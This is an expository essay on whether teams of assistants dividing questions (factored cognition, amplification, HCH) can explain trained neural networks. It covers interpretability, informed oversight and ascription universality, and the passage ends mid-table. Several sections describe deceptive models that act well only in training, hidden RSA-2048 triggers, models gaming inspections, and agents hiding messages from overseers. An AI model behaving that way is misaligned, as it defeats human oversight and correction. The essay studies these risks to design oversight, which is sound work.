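# Can understanding a neural network be divided into questions for assistant agents?

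## Background: explaining a neural network with the help of assistants

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do difficult intellectual work by splitting it into small questions, giving each question to a separate worker who sees little of the whole, and assembling the answers. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was testing the idea by 2018, drawing on proposals by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. Both wanted a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too technical for one person, even an expert, to check. A team of assistants might be able to check such work if each had a manageable question.

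Sometimes people need to check the AI system itself. Modern AI systems are neural networks, built by an automatic training process that doesn't produce an explanation of how they work. Working out such an explanation is hard intellectual work, and several plans for building advanced AI safely rely on someone (usually a person with many AI assistants) being able to do it. Factored cognition could easily work for comparing two transit plans but fail for explaining a neural network.

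### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called its *weights*. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that slightly improve the outputs, and after training they stay fixed. The *activations* are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they differ from input to input.

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment of its input, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the attention stage, several *attention heads* work in parallel, each copying information from one position in the text to another, so that the vector for a pronoun can receive information about the noun it refers to. In the second stage, an *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies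 the vector by one table of weights, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second table. The function's outputs are the activations of the MLP layer's *neurons*. Each stage adds its result to the vectors it received.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) used a small transformer to answer questions such as how far apart two points are in a graph of 64 points. It used vectors of 512 numbers, and each layer had eight attention heads and an MLP four times as wide as the vector. A standard layer of that shape has about 3 million weights, and the six layers that read the input have about 19 million in total. Commercial language models are thousands of times larger.

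The developers of such a network can print out every weight, but they would learn almost nothing from the printout. They could reproduce the network's answer by working through the arithmetic by hand, but they would have to do it all again to predict the next answer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Guessing these mechanisms is also unreliable. Some image models recognise elephants by the texture of the hide rather than the shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a method from the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

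Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find such mechanisms. To introduce its basic vocabulary, suppose a language model receives the text "Anna's birthday is in March and Ben's is in June. Anna was born in" and continues it with "March".

A *component* is any unit of the network that a researcher chooses to study, such as one attention head or one MLP layer. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word names a month". The network usually represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a pattern of numbers that grows stronger as the property becomes more marked. A *circuit* is the set of components, with their connections, that produces a particular behaviour. Here, the circuit might consist of a head that links the second "Anna" to the first and another head that copies the nearby month.

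Researchers test a guess like that with an *intervention*, which means changing a component's activity and seeing how the output changes. *Ablation* removes the activity. If the model no longer ranks "March" above "June" when the researcher sets the copying head's output to zero, the head matters for this behaviour. *Patching* replaces the activity with activity from another input. The researcher runs the model on the same text with "May" in place of "March", records the copying head's activity, and inserts it into the original run. If the model now outputs "May", the head carries the month, and not just the name or the position of the word.

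According to Sharkey and colleagues, taking a network apart involves three steps: break it into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses. If a test fails, the researcher looks for better hypotheses or better parts. It seems possible to divide this work among a team, but choosing the parts may be the first difficulty, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

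### The question tree

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea through a thought experiment. There are some questions you can answer in fifteen minutes with a computer. You could answer more if, during that time, you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies are as able and motivated as you are and also have fifteen minutes each, but they work so fast that their answers seem to you to arrive at once. If each copy had 100 assistants of its own, that would add 10,000 more, and those assistants could have assistants too, and so on. Ought asks which tasks would stay out of reach however many levels were added.

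Ought (2018) gave the scheme definite rules in a talk that describes the project in more detail. Each question gets a workspace, where one person works for a short time and can write notes, ask subquestions, or reply. A different person answers each subquestion in the same way, so the questions form a tree, and a budget limits the tree's size. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, so that no understanding can build up unrecorded in one person's head. Ought treats it as an open question whether such a tree can match one person thinking for a long time, and whether a large enough tree can do better than any other systematic method.

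A person can't paste a whole book into a question, so Ought lets questions contain *pointers*, references to large objects that the next worker can open piece by piece. This matters a lot for neural networks, whose weights are such an object. Christiano and colleagues take a similar approach to questions about a very large body of material. Answering such a question may require understanding all of the material, but it may be possible to split the question without looking at all of it, and to keep splitting until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

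Suppose the person at the top of a tree has to explain why the invented model above wrote "March". They ask which heads, when ablated, make the model stop preferring that answer. An assistant opens the pointer to the network, runs the ablations and reports two heads. Two other assistants take one head each and use patching to find out what it copies and from where. The person at the top reads their two short replies and writes that one head finds the earlier mention of Anna and the other copies the month beside it. Assembling the answers to subquestions into an answer to the question above them is called *recombination*. Nobody in the tree has seen more than a small part of the network. But this example is easy because the person at the top knew what to ask and each head had a job that can be described in one sentence.

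Ought points out that a tree of this kind can carry out any algorithm, given enough workers. So if factored cognition fails on some problem, the reason would be that the workers could not *come up with* the right algorithm in fifteen-minute pieces. In the modular addition case, somebody had to think of Fourier transforms. Ought's remedy is to have the tree choose the method too, so that the first subquestion is what approach to take and the second is what result it gives. Ought acknowledges in the talk that this may not be enough for problems where people normally build up concepts over weeks. A reader halfway through a mathematics textbook solves the next exercise with intuitions from all the earlier ones, and it was not clear to Ought how a succession of newcomers would replace those intuitions.

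Christiano calls the limiting case of the tree *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with access to a machine that answers exactly as that same person would with access to the same machine. The result is an endless tree of humans who consult one another. Nobody can build HCH, but it describes the target of a training scheme.

### Training AI assistants

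A tree with 100 branches at every level soon requires more people than exist. Christiano's *amplification* avoids this by training an AI model to imitate a small team, then building the next team from copies of the trained model. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and run four processes in parallel.

1. H receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, puts it to X and reads the reply. After a fixed number of rounds H writes an answer.
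2. A second model learns from transcripts of these sessions to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the replies, because H's own time is scarce.
3. This imitation of H, working with copies of X, answers a large number of further questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, so that it learns to give at once the answer that the team reached together.

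At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. X then learns the answers H can give without help. This lets H answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones that X can answer. X learns those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. If all goes well, X eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

The scheme's key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues remark that an improvement of 10 per cent from ten copies would still give a useful training signal. They tried the method on five toy problems. One was to apply a given rearrangement of 64 items up to 63 times, where the obvious way to apply it 2k times is to apply it k times, then k times again. X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, and it needed tens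 of thousands of example splits, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of example answers. However, a hand-written program played the part of H in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues state outright that the results provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

Training does not preserve the tree. X learns to reproduce the team's answers, but it may do so in a completely different way, including by heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in independent pieces is often much less efficient. But even if a person endorsed every step of the teaching, the result is one more network that nobody understands. Ought therefore expected the training step to need interpretability methods, with which the team could examine the internals of its fast successor.

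In *recursive reward modelling*, by contrast, the assistants help a person judge another agent. In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent is trained to score well according to that model. This fails when the person can't tell good outcomes from bad. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) expect this problem in some domains, including machine code, folded proteins and the internal activations of a neural network. Their procedure first trains an agent on a task simple enough for a person to judge unaided. That agent then helps the person evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. To train an agent to write novels, for example, the person would use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess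 the flow of the prose. The paper lists interpreting the new agent's internals among the tasks a helper might do, along with summarising large quantities of data and solving subproblems, but doesn't discuss it further.

Leike and colleagues set two conditions. First, the split has to be exhaustive, because the new agent may drift in an arbitrary direction on any aspect that no assistant assesses. They propose that one agent suggest how to split the evaluation and another look for what the suggestion leaves out. Second, errors must not accumulate from one level to the next, which they call an important open question. Both conditions rest on the assumption that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. They reply that the assumption holds again if the person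 also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. But "Is this network safe?" is a yes-or-no question, so the reply assumes that somebody can explain the network and somebody else can check the explanation, which is what is in dispute.

### Where the assistants look inside

One reason to look inside a system is that testing it on many inputs can miss catastrophic behavior. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, repeats an example of Christiano's. RSA-2048 is a very large published number whose prime factors nobody has yet found. Imagine a model that behaves well until its input contains those factors, and then does something catastrophic. Testers can't construct that input without first factoring the number, but someone may publish the factors after the model is in use.

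Testing can go further if a second AI system searches for inputs on which the first fails, but this search has the same limitation. A proof that the model never behaves badly on any input would settle the matter, but nobody can formally define bad behavior. The remaining option is transparency, which means looking at the computation and finding the part that checks for the factors. This requires an overseer who understands the model better than people ordinarily understand networks, and amplification seems like a way to supply one. Christiano's version relaxes the search. The second system only has to *describe* a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer judges how the model would behave in it. Because nobody can run a model on a description, the overseer has to work out the answer by examining the model's computation.

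Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, builds several complete plans around such an overseer. He writes M for the model in training and Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to M. In the simplest plan, M learns to imitate Amp(M), as in amplification, and Amp(M) periodically inspects M for signs of deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. In this literature, a deceptive model is one that can tell training from use and behaves well only so that training won't change it. Another plan makes the inspector's verdict part of the training signal, in the hope of steering M away from deception before any appears. Hubinger notes that M may then learn to pass the inspection without meeting the condition it was meant to check. He also adds this kind of inspection to recursive reward modelling and to debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue before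 a human judge. In debate, each system can search the other's internals for evidence of bad intent.

The overseer in these plans has a large task. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists useful information to extract from M: which facts about the world inform its outputs, including facts it never states; which factors most affect its decisions; what it would do in situations that nobody can stage; and, if it carries out some kind of search, what it is searching for. Hubinger also looks for a smaller task. An overseer might only need to confirm that M is *myopic*, meaning that it selects each output by a fixed standard and not by the output's later consequences, because a myopic model would have no use for deception. Confirming this still requires knowing how M works.

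Hubinger leaves open how the overseer would find these things out, and he gives no question tree for the inspection. He says that whether it could catch a model that hides its reasoning depends heavily on the transparency tools available. He argues that the overseer will be at least as strong as whatever M learned to imitate, but adds that M may come to outdo what it imitated, and that hiding might be easier than finding even when the model is weaker. He says amplification can handle hard tasks as long as a person can always break them down into easier ones, but would fall short if the tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of humans can't reproduce.

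Inspecting M also requires much more of the team than training did. A team that is 10 per cent better than one copy of X is good enough to learn from. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* says that to inspect M, the team has to know more about M than M does (the next section covers ascription universality, Christiano's formal version of this condition). The essay's reason for hope is that Amp(M) includes M, so the team can draw on anything M can. That argument seems weaker for questions about M's own mechanism. Native speakers of Finnish use its case endings correctly, but most of them could not write the grammar, and a committee of them wouldn't automatically do better. Similarly, if a network adds by Fourier transform, a hundred copies of it may still be unable to report that.

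Under Hubinger's plans, an overseer who doesn't understand a model withholds approval by default. This is sensible, but it protects against opaque models only by rejecting them. The plans can produce something useful only if some model is both competitive and acceptable, and transparent enough for the overseer to verify this. Hubinger regards this as the most critical of his conditions.

### The hypothesis

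The hypothesis is that assistants who each see only a small part of the problem can together produce a correct explanation of why a trained network behaves as it does. It is false if, for some important behaviours, nobody can find or check the explanation without holding much of the network, or much of the investigation, in mind at once.

The hypothesis needs four claims, and someone could accept any of them while doubting the next.

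1. The network has separable parts, which a person or an AI agent can understand without understanding everything else. If what a head does depends on hundreds of other components, no assistant with a limited context can describe it correctly.
2. Explanations of the parts combine into an explanation of the whole. Correct reports on every head and every MLP layer might still leave out how they interact.
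3. Assistants can discover the explanation piece by piece. Someone has to choose the parts and think of the right hypothesis, and a finished explanation may divide neatly even though only a person who had seen everything could have found it.
4. A person can rely on the assembled answer. At the top of the tree sits someone who has read a few summaries and has inspected almost none of the network, and some of the assistants who wrote those summaries may be copies of the model under inspection.

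## What counts as understanding a network

People want explanations of networks for different reasons. A bank that uses a network to assess loan applications may only want to know how it will treat next month's applicants. An engineer who has to remove a fault needs to know which component to change. The overseer in Hubinger's plans wants to find out whatever the network has worked out about its situation, and a scientist may want to see how the whole thing fits together. So a "correct explanation" of a network could mean at least four things:

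1. *Prediction.* Someone can tell what the network will output on new inputs.
2. *Mechanism.* Someone can describe how the network produces its outputs, well enough to predict the effect of an intervention.
3. *Knowledge.* The overseer knows whatever the network knows that bears on a decision.
4. *Grasp.* One person sees how it all hangs together.

A team of assistants could meet some of these standards and miss others, so it matters which one a given plan needs.

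### Prediction

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely. Someone can predict a network's behaviour without knowing its mechanisms, and so without understanding it in this sense. For example, if the small transformer that learned modular addition makes no mistakes, anyone who knows clock arithmetic can predict its answer to every sum. But the same person may not know that it uses a Fourier transform, and couldn't say what would go wrong if a researcher ablated half its neurons.

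The words "arbitrary inputs" matter because a tester could predict every output of the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 until someone publishes those factors. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares a network treated as a black box to an oracle. People may have good reasons to believe an oracle, such as its past record, but those reasons have nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

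Anyone who has a network's weights can get every prediction about it right, including the effect of an ablation, by running the network. A large enough tree of assistants could do the same arithmetic by hand, but nobody would call that understanding. So the predictions have to come from something other than the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the idea that an explanation compresses what it explains, meaning that it is shorter than the observations and people can use it to reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that compression isn't enough, since turning a document into a zip file doesn't help anyone understand it. The explanation has to be short in a form that a person can use.

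### Mechanism

Suppose an assistant reports that one head in the birthday example finds the earlier mention of Anna and another copies the month beside it. Ablating the first head should then leave the second without the information it needs to copy the right month, and the model should rank "March" and "June" about equally. If the model stops naming months altogether, the report is wrong or incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues ask for tests of this kind, in which people use an explanation to predict what ablating or activating one component will do to particular other components. A more demanding test is to replace parts of the network with simple handmade ones, as Cammarata and colleagues, whose work the review describes, did to check their account of a curve detector in an image network.

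Tests like these matter because plausible descriptions are easy to produce. People usually guess what a direction in the activations represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, also described in the review, people did this for the language model BERT and found very different meanings for the same direction depending on which collection of text the inputs came from.

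Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the mechanism standard more precise. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate results at each layer closely match the network's activations at that layer, on the inputs under study. Ordinary clock arithmetic is behaviourally faithful to the modular addition network but not explanatorily faithful, because its steps (add the numbers, then subtract if the total is too large) don't correspond to anything in the network, which works with waves.

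Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people always interpret a network at some chosen precision, and by some chosen measure of precision. A rough explanation may be enough for steering a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more precise one. At the highest precision, the explanation fills up with noise. Somebody therefore has to decide how precise the answers in a question tree should be, based on what the explanation is for.

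A person could meet the mechanism standard and still miss something important that the network has learned. Suppose assistants find a direction in the bank's loan network and identify which components write to it and which read from it. They correctly predict that suppressing it will turn 300 refusals into approvals, but nobody can tell what the direction represents. It might track forged payslips, in which case the network detects a fraud that the bank doesn't know about, or it might track the applicants' ethnicity, in which case the bank may be breaking the law. The assistants' description of the mechanism would be equally accurate in both cases.

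With luck, somebody would eventually name that direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about *alien concepts*, which a network uses but nobody can translate into human terms. They conjecture that few or no important concepts are alien. The strong form of their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. They give no argument that either form is true, and say only that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without something like the principle.

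### The informed oversight problem

The knowledge standard comes from a problem about rewards described in *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. An agent produces an action y, and a smarter overseer decides the agent's reward. The overseer wants to encourage actions with a high U(y), which measures how good the action really is. This works if the reward is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, meaning the agent can't foresee where the estimate will be too high or too low. The overseer's greater intelligence doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may have had thoughts while choosing y that the overseer never had.

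For example, an agent might solve a Sudoku that has many solutions and hand over half the squares. The overseer has to judge whether those squares belong to any complete solution. They can solve the puzzle themselves, but most of their solutions won't match the agent's half. Or the overseer might want pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If they can't tell which pictures contain one, they have to give every picture the same score, so the agent has no reason to leave the messages out.

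As a commenter on the entry points out, the Sudoku is the easier case. The agent can justify its answer by showing the rest of the grid, and the overseer can reward it for doing so. No short proof shows that a cat picture contains no hidden message. A short proof is possible only when there is a message, and the agent that hid it would have to supply the proof.

One attempted solution is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes along with the action. The overseer would then have all the information the agent has, but would need to understand something about how the agent thinks, and Arbital describes a method that assumes less as preferable. For a neural network, this solution amounts to interpretability. But here the overseer only needs to learn that the picture contains a message, without knowing the full mechanism, such as which layer put the message there.

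### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer who would never be in this position. In his definition, A is a question-answering system, such as a person with a tree of assistants, and C is any computation that A might have to oversee, such as the whole process of training a network and then running it on a new input. Roughly, A is *ascription universal* if it is better informed than every such C. To make this more exact, he has to say what A believes, what C believes, and what it means for one of them to be better informed.

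Christiano's method for finding out what the overseer A believes is to ask it in a fixed language L, such as English with compound terms of any length. If A replies that there are probably infinitely many twin primes, the method counts that as A's belief. The method would fail for a liar or, if L is English, for someone who only speaks Spanish. Christiano accepts this limitation because an overseer is only useful for what it can tell people.

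A network may not speak English, and it may not be honest, so asking isn't enough for C. Christiano lists several other ways to ascribe beliefs to it:

- Treat C as trying to achieve something, and infer what it must believe. From the moves of a chess program, someone might infer that it believes a certain line of play wins for black.
- Look at how C's behaviour depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for a certain number, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then C "knows" that the number is prime.
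- Apply either method to a part of C, or to C under particular conditions. A system that answers differently in Spanish and in English might have two sets of beliefs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a more specific test for networks from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Under this test, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, the network uses this information in its task, and a researcher can patch the pattern so that the network responds to an input without the property as if it had it. This test looks like a good candidate for the second method on Christiano's list.

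Christiano requires A to be better informed than C on *every* reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C, instead of choosing one method. He admits that "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition. The main condition is that the method of ascribing beliefs must not itself do the difficult reasoning. For instance, it would be unreasonable to say that a program that answers "yes" to every question believes Fermat's last theorem.

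What does it mean to be better informed? The obvious definition, that A's estimate of every quantity is more accurate than C's, asks too much. Even a true fact can move a belief in the wrong direction: someone who sees a neighbour carrying an umbrella will expect rain, and may be wrong. Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the point of view of an observer, such as the developer who has to decide whether to rely on A. Write 𝔼¹[X] for A's estimate of a quantity X, 𝔼²[X] for the estimate ascribed to C, and 𝔼[X] for the observer's own. (Each estimate is an expectation, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.) Then 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼², from the observer's point of view, if

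𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded X and every "nice" Φ.

Here X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as one that is 1 if a bridge will stand for fifty years and 0 if it won't. The vertical bar means "given", and Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is information about what A and C believe. "Nice" means this information is simple to define and open in the product topology. Roughly, it can concern only finitely many of their beliefs and can't depend on any exact value. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning this information. The right side is what the observer then expects A's estimate of X to be.

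Suppose the observer learns that A puts the bridge's chances at about 0.9 and C puts them at about 0.2. The right side of the equation is now about 0.9. If the observer lowers their own estimate to 0.6 because they think C has noticed something A missed, the equation fails. If they stay at 0.9 because they trust A to have accounted for the reasons for C's doubts, it holds. If they learn only C's estimate, they may well become more pessimistic, and the equation still holds as long as they expect A to be equally pessimistic. C's beliefs can therefore be informative without breaking the equation, provided that A already has the information.

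No fixed A could dominate every C, since some computations will always have more sophisticated beliefs than A. So Christiano lets A depend on C, written A[C]. In the idealised case, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so a more complex C gets a longer debate or a larger tree. In the practical case, A[C] can also use C as a hint. If C trains a network, A[C] might be a debate between systems that share weights and activations with that network throughout its training. Ideally A[C] would be only slightly more powerful than C, since otherwise safe oversight would need far more resources than the system it oversees.

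A family of systems A[·] is ascription universal, for a given observer and language, if for every computation C, the beliefs that A[C] states in that language dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. Christiano describes several computations that would be hard to dominate, including one whose reasoning is unlike any that people use. His practical candidates for A include HCH equipped with interpretability methods, but he thinks none of these candidates is plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

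### Objections to the definition

Domination describes the observer's trust, and the observer could be wrong. Christiano replies that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen. If C has a plan to trick A, domination means that the observer doesn't expect the plan to work, so the original reason for worry is gone. Bad things might still happen, and people should keep looking for other reasons to expect them. In the comments, he gives the example of C designing a computer with a back door. If the back door is going to work, A[C] will know about it, though C might still get lucky with an assumption that A considers silly.

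Wei Dai, who has discussed Christiano's plans with him at length, found a technical problem. The equation fails for anything that only the observer knows, such as a random number that they have just thought of. He suggested a weaker condition:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

In words, once the observer knows A's estimate of X, learning more about A and C should not change the observer's own estimate. Christiano agreed that a universal A has to know every fact the observer knows, and that it would be nice to drop this requirement, but he showed that Dai's condition still has it. Suppose that A and C have both worked out two difficult results, the first of which is 0 and the second 1. X is the first result if a coin landed heads and the second if it landed tails. Only the observer has seen that it landed tails, so A estimates X at 0.5. The observer doesn't know either result and also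 starts at 0.5, but moves to 1 after learning that A believes the second result is 1. Dai's condition therefore fails, although C knew nothing that A didn't.

This requirement causes particular trouble for factored cognition. To keep HCH safe, Christiano wants to limit what each human in it can read, but people have some knowledge and skills that they can only use when they see a lot at once. A doctor might recognise a disease from a whole scan but not from any small square of it. If the observer has such a skill and the humans in the tree don't, the tree isn't universal from the observer's point of view. Christiano proposes judging universality from a point of view that also lacks the skill. A commenter saw no reason to trust such a point of view over one's own. Christiano answered that you should be fairly happy with an AI system that you would expect to be safe if you knew little chemistry,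 even though it might cause some disaster that a chemist would foresee. He also called this dependence on a point of view an artefact of a deficient definition, which he expected to replace. His answer seems weaker if the missing skill is seeing a pattern across a whole network, since that pattern may be what the overseer is looking for.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone can infer beliefs from a computation. He had argued earlier that an agent's preferences can't in general be inferred from its behaviour, even with a rule that favours simple answers, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and irrationality. He thought the same was true of beliefs, so people would be *prescribing* beliefs to C rather than discovering them. Christiano told another commenter that he doesn't assume there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes.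 Since A has to beat every reasonable ascription, nobody needs to find the right one, and arbitrary ones do no harm. Someone may say that an addition program has beliefs about what pleases God, but these are easy to beat. C is hard to dominate only when its computation makes its beliefs accurate. This answers most of Armstrong's objection, though it makes the definition depend even more on the word "reasonable".

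Dai also asked whether an overseer has to reverse-engineer all of a model or only enough to make sure that it isn't doing something malign. Christiano answered that the overseer has to find out what facts the model has learned, whether or not they relate to harm, but doesn't have to fully understand what the model does. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Fitting a line is much easier than designing a good linear model by hand, and the user doesn't have to explain each number in the result, yet the line probably contains no knowledge that the user lacks.

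Christiano would also let an overseer rely on an intuition simply because it works. If a mathematician like Ramanujan keeps guessing theorems that others then prove, people can trust the next guess without knowing where it came from. They have to look beyond that track record when the same intuition also implies things nobody can check, and especially when its source may be giving true answers to win trust that it plans to exploit later. In that case, the overseer also has to know about that plan.

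But knowing everything that a model knows isn't always enough to predict what it will do. The model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 doesn't know the factors, and it may not have any belief about what it will do when given them. It may just contain a check and a response that it has never used. An overseer who shared all its current beliefs could still fail to predict that response, and so would meet the knowledge standard but fail the prediction and mechanism standards. Hubinger's overseer has to rule out such triggers before anyone uses the model, and therefore needs to understand some of the mechanism as well as know everything the model knows.

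### Grasp

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who follow the philosophers Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, someone understands a phenomenon when they *grasp* an accurate explanation of it, which takes more than having the explanation. A student can memorise a proof without knowing why it needs its second assumption. If the student grasped the proof, they could rebuild lines they had forgotten and see what would go wrong without that assumption. Developers who can print out every weight of a network are like the student who has only memorised the proof.

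Grasp doesn't guarantee the other standards either. Someone who has studied the modular addition network may see how waves can act like a clock face and be able to explain it to a friend. But if a researcher ablates one neuron in a particular copy of the network, this person may be unable to predict what will happen, because they don't know which neurons carry which wave.

Can a group understand something that none of its members understands? The philosopher John Hardwig asked a similar question about knowledge in the article *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, whose work was too large and too specialised for any one of them to have done alone. Hardwig thought that in such cases, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by trusting those who have it, or the group is what knows it.

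Relying on other people's answers works less well for grasp. A houseguest can learn from a plumber that the boiler failed because of a faulty valve without seeing how a valve can stop a boiler. In the same way, the person at the top of a question tree can learn a great deal about a network from assistants' replies without seeing how any of it fits together. The grasp standard requires one person to grasp the network, though it may also be fair to say that the tree as a whole grasps it if the tree can answer new questions about what would happen if some part were different.

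Suppose that assistants study a network with 2,000 components. They write a correct page on each component and on each of the 20,000 connections that matter. The pages record in plain language what each component represents. A user can ask what the network will output on a new input, what will happen if someone ablates a particular head, or what information the network has about a loan applicant. Each time, the tree finds the thirty or so relevant pages, gives each to a different worker, and assembles a correct answer, so it meets the prediction, mechanism and knowledge standards. Yet nobody grasps how the network works. One person could read the whole archive in about eighteen working weeks, at two minutes a page, but would have forgotten most of it by the end.

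The tree could write a ten-page summary that the person at the top could grasp, but the summary would only support rough predictions, so that person would understand the network less precisely than the tree can answer questions about it. A better hope is that the archive is much longer than it needs to be. Twenty thousand pages about the modular addition network might shrink to a few paragraphs once somebody noticed the Fourier transform. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong conjecture implies that something like this is always possible for whatever matters, given enough time, memory aids and good concise explanations. But somebody would still have to notice the pattern, and in this example no worker sees more than a page.

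For many purposes the lack of grasp may not matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall Edmund Husserl's complaint that the sciences had become so specialised that nobody had a unified understanding of science. Science has still continued to produce reliable results. An overseer who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive its users could also manage without grasp if the tree's answers were reliable. The factored cognition hypothesis is that assistants can produce a correct explanation together, so a tree that met the mechanism and knowledge standards would be enough to make it true. If grasp turns out to be necessary, it will probably be because someone needs it to ask the right questions.

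## Splitting the network and splitting the investigation

In the birthday example, each assistant studied one attention head, so the team divided the work along the same lines as the network. When the two divisions match, they are easy to confuse. *Splitting the network* means dividing its computation into parts, such as a head that finds a name and a head that copies a month. *Splitting the investigation* means dividing the work of explaining the network into subquestions, which may or may not follow those parts. Detectives, for example, can divide a murder case by witness or by suspect, even though the murder was a single event.

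### A network that splits neatly

Both kinds of splitting work well on a tiny two-layer transformer called frac_prevs. At each position in a row of letters, it outputs the fraction of the letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built the original with a compiler that turns a short, readable program into transformer weights, so they knew the network's mechanism before anyone studied it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents a retrained version, with weights more like those of an ordinary network, and asked them what its components do.

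The two components that matter are the MLP in the first layer and one attention head in the second. Suppose Mira studies the MLP, Tom studies the head, and Ines combines their reports.

Mira compares the MLP layer's output for different letters. When an agent of Khan and colleagues did this, the output for "x" lay about 2.65 away from the output for any other letter, while the outputs for the other letters lay within 0.07 of one another. The agent then patched the output for "c" into a position that held an "x", and the network responded almost exactly as if the letter had been "c". Mira can therefore report that this layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. (The real marks are vectors, but 1 and 0 will do.)

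Tom looks at how much the head attends to each position. At the first position, all its attention goes to the first letter. At the second, its attention is split equally between the first two letters, and at the third, equally among the first three. He reports that the head takes a plain average of whatever it reads from the positions so far.

Ines puts the two reports together:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
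|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | c | x | a |
| Mira's mark | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom's average of the marks so far | 0/1 = 0 | (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 | (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3 |

Noticing that an average of ones and zeros is the fraction of ones requires both answers. Mira couldn't have noticed it alone, because for all she knows, the next layer counts the marks or only checks whether there are any. Tom couldn't have either, because the same head would output the fraction of vowels if the MLP layer marked vowels, or an average price if the layer recorded prices.

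Ines can also catch some mistakes. One agent in the study wrongly reported that the head attends more to positions with an "x". Suppose Tom makes this mistake and says that an "x" gets three times the weight of any other letter. Ines then works out that the network should output 3/4 at the second position and 3/5 at the third. The real outputs are 1/2 and 1/3, so at least one report must be wrong, though she can't yet tell whose. The agent in the study also wrote that the head "computes the running fraction", and Ines would miss the mistake if she relied on that description instead of doing the arithmetic.

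Khan and colleagues did not divide the work this strictly. They told the agents which components to study, and agents working on later components could see earlier findings. The agent that wrote the summary also saw examples of inputs and outputs, and was told to trust the examples if the mechanisms conflicted with them. It could have guessed "the fraction of x so far" from 0, 1/2, 1/3 without using the reports, so a correct summary is only weak evidence that the agent had combined them. In a stricter tree, Ines would not see the examples until she had made her prediction.

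### Other ways to divide the work

Ines could have divided the same investigation in at least four ways:

| Division | What one assistant sees | What that assistant might report |
|---|---|---|
| By component | The MLP layer's activity on many inputs | It marks each "x". |
| By kind of input | The network's outputs on rows with exactly one "x" | If the "x" is at position k, the outputs are 0 before it, then 1/k, 1/(k + 1) and so on. |
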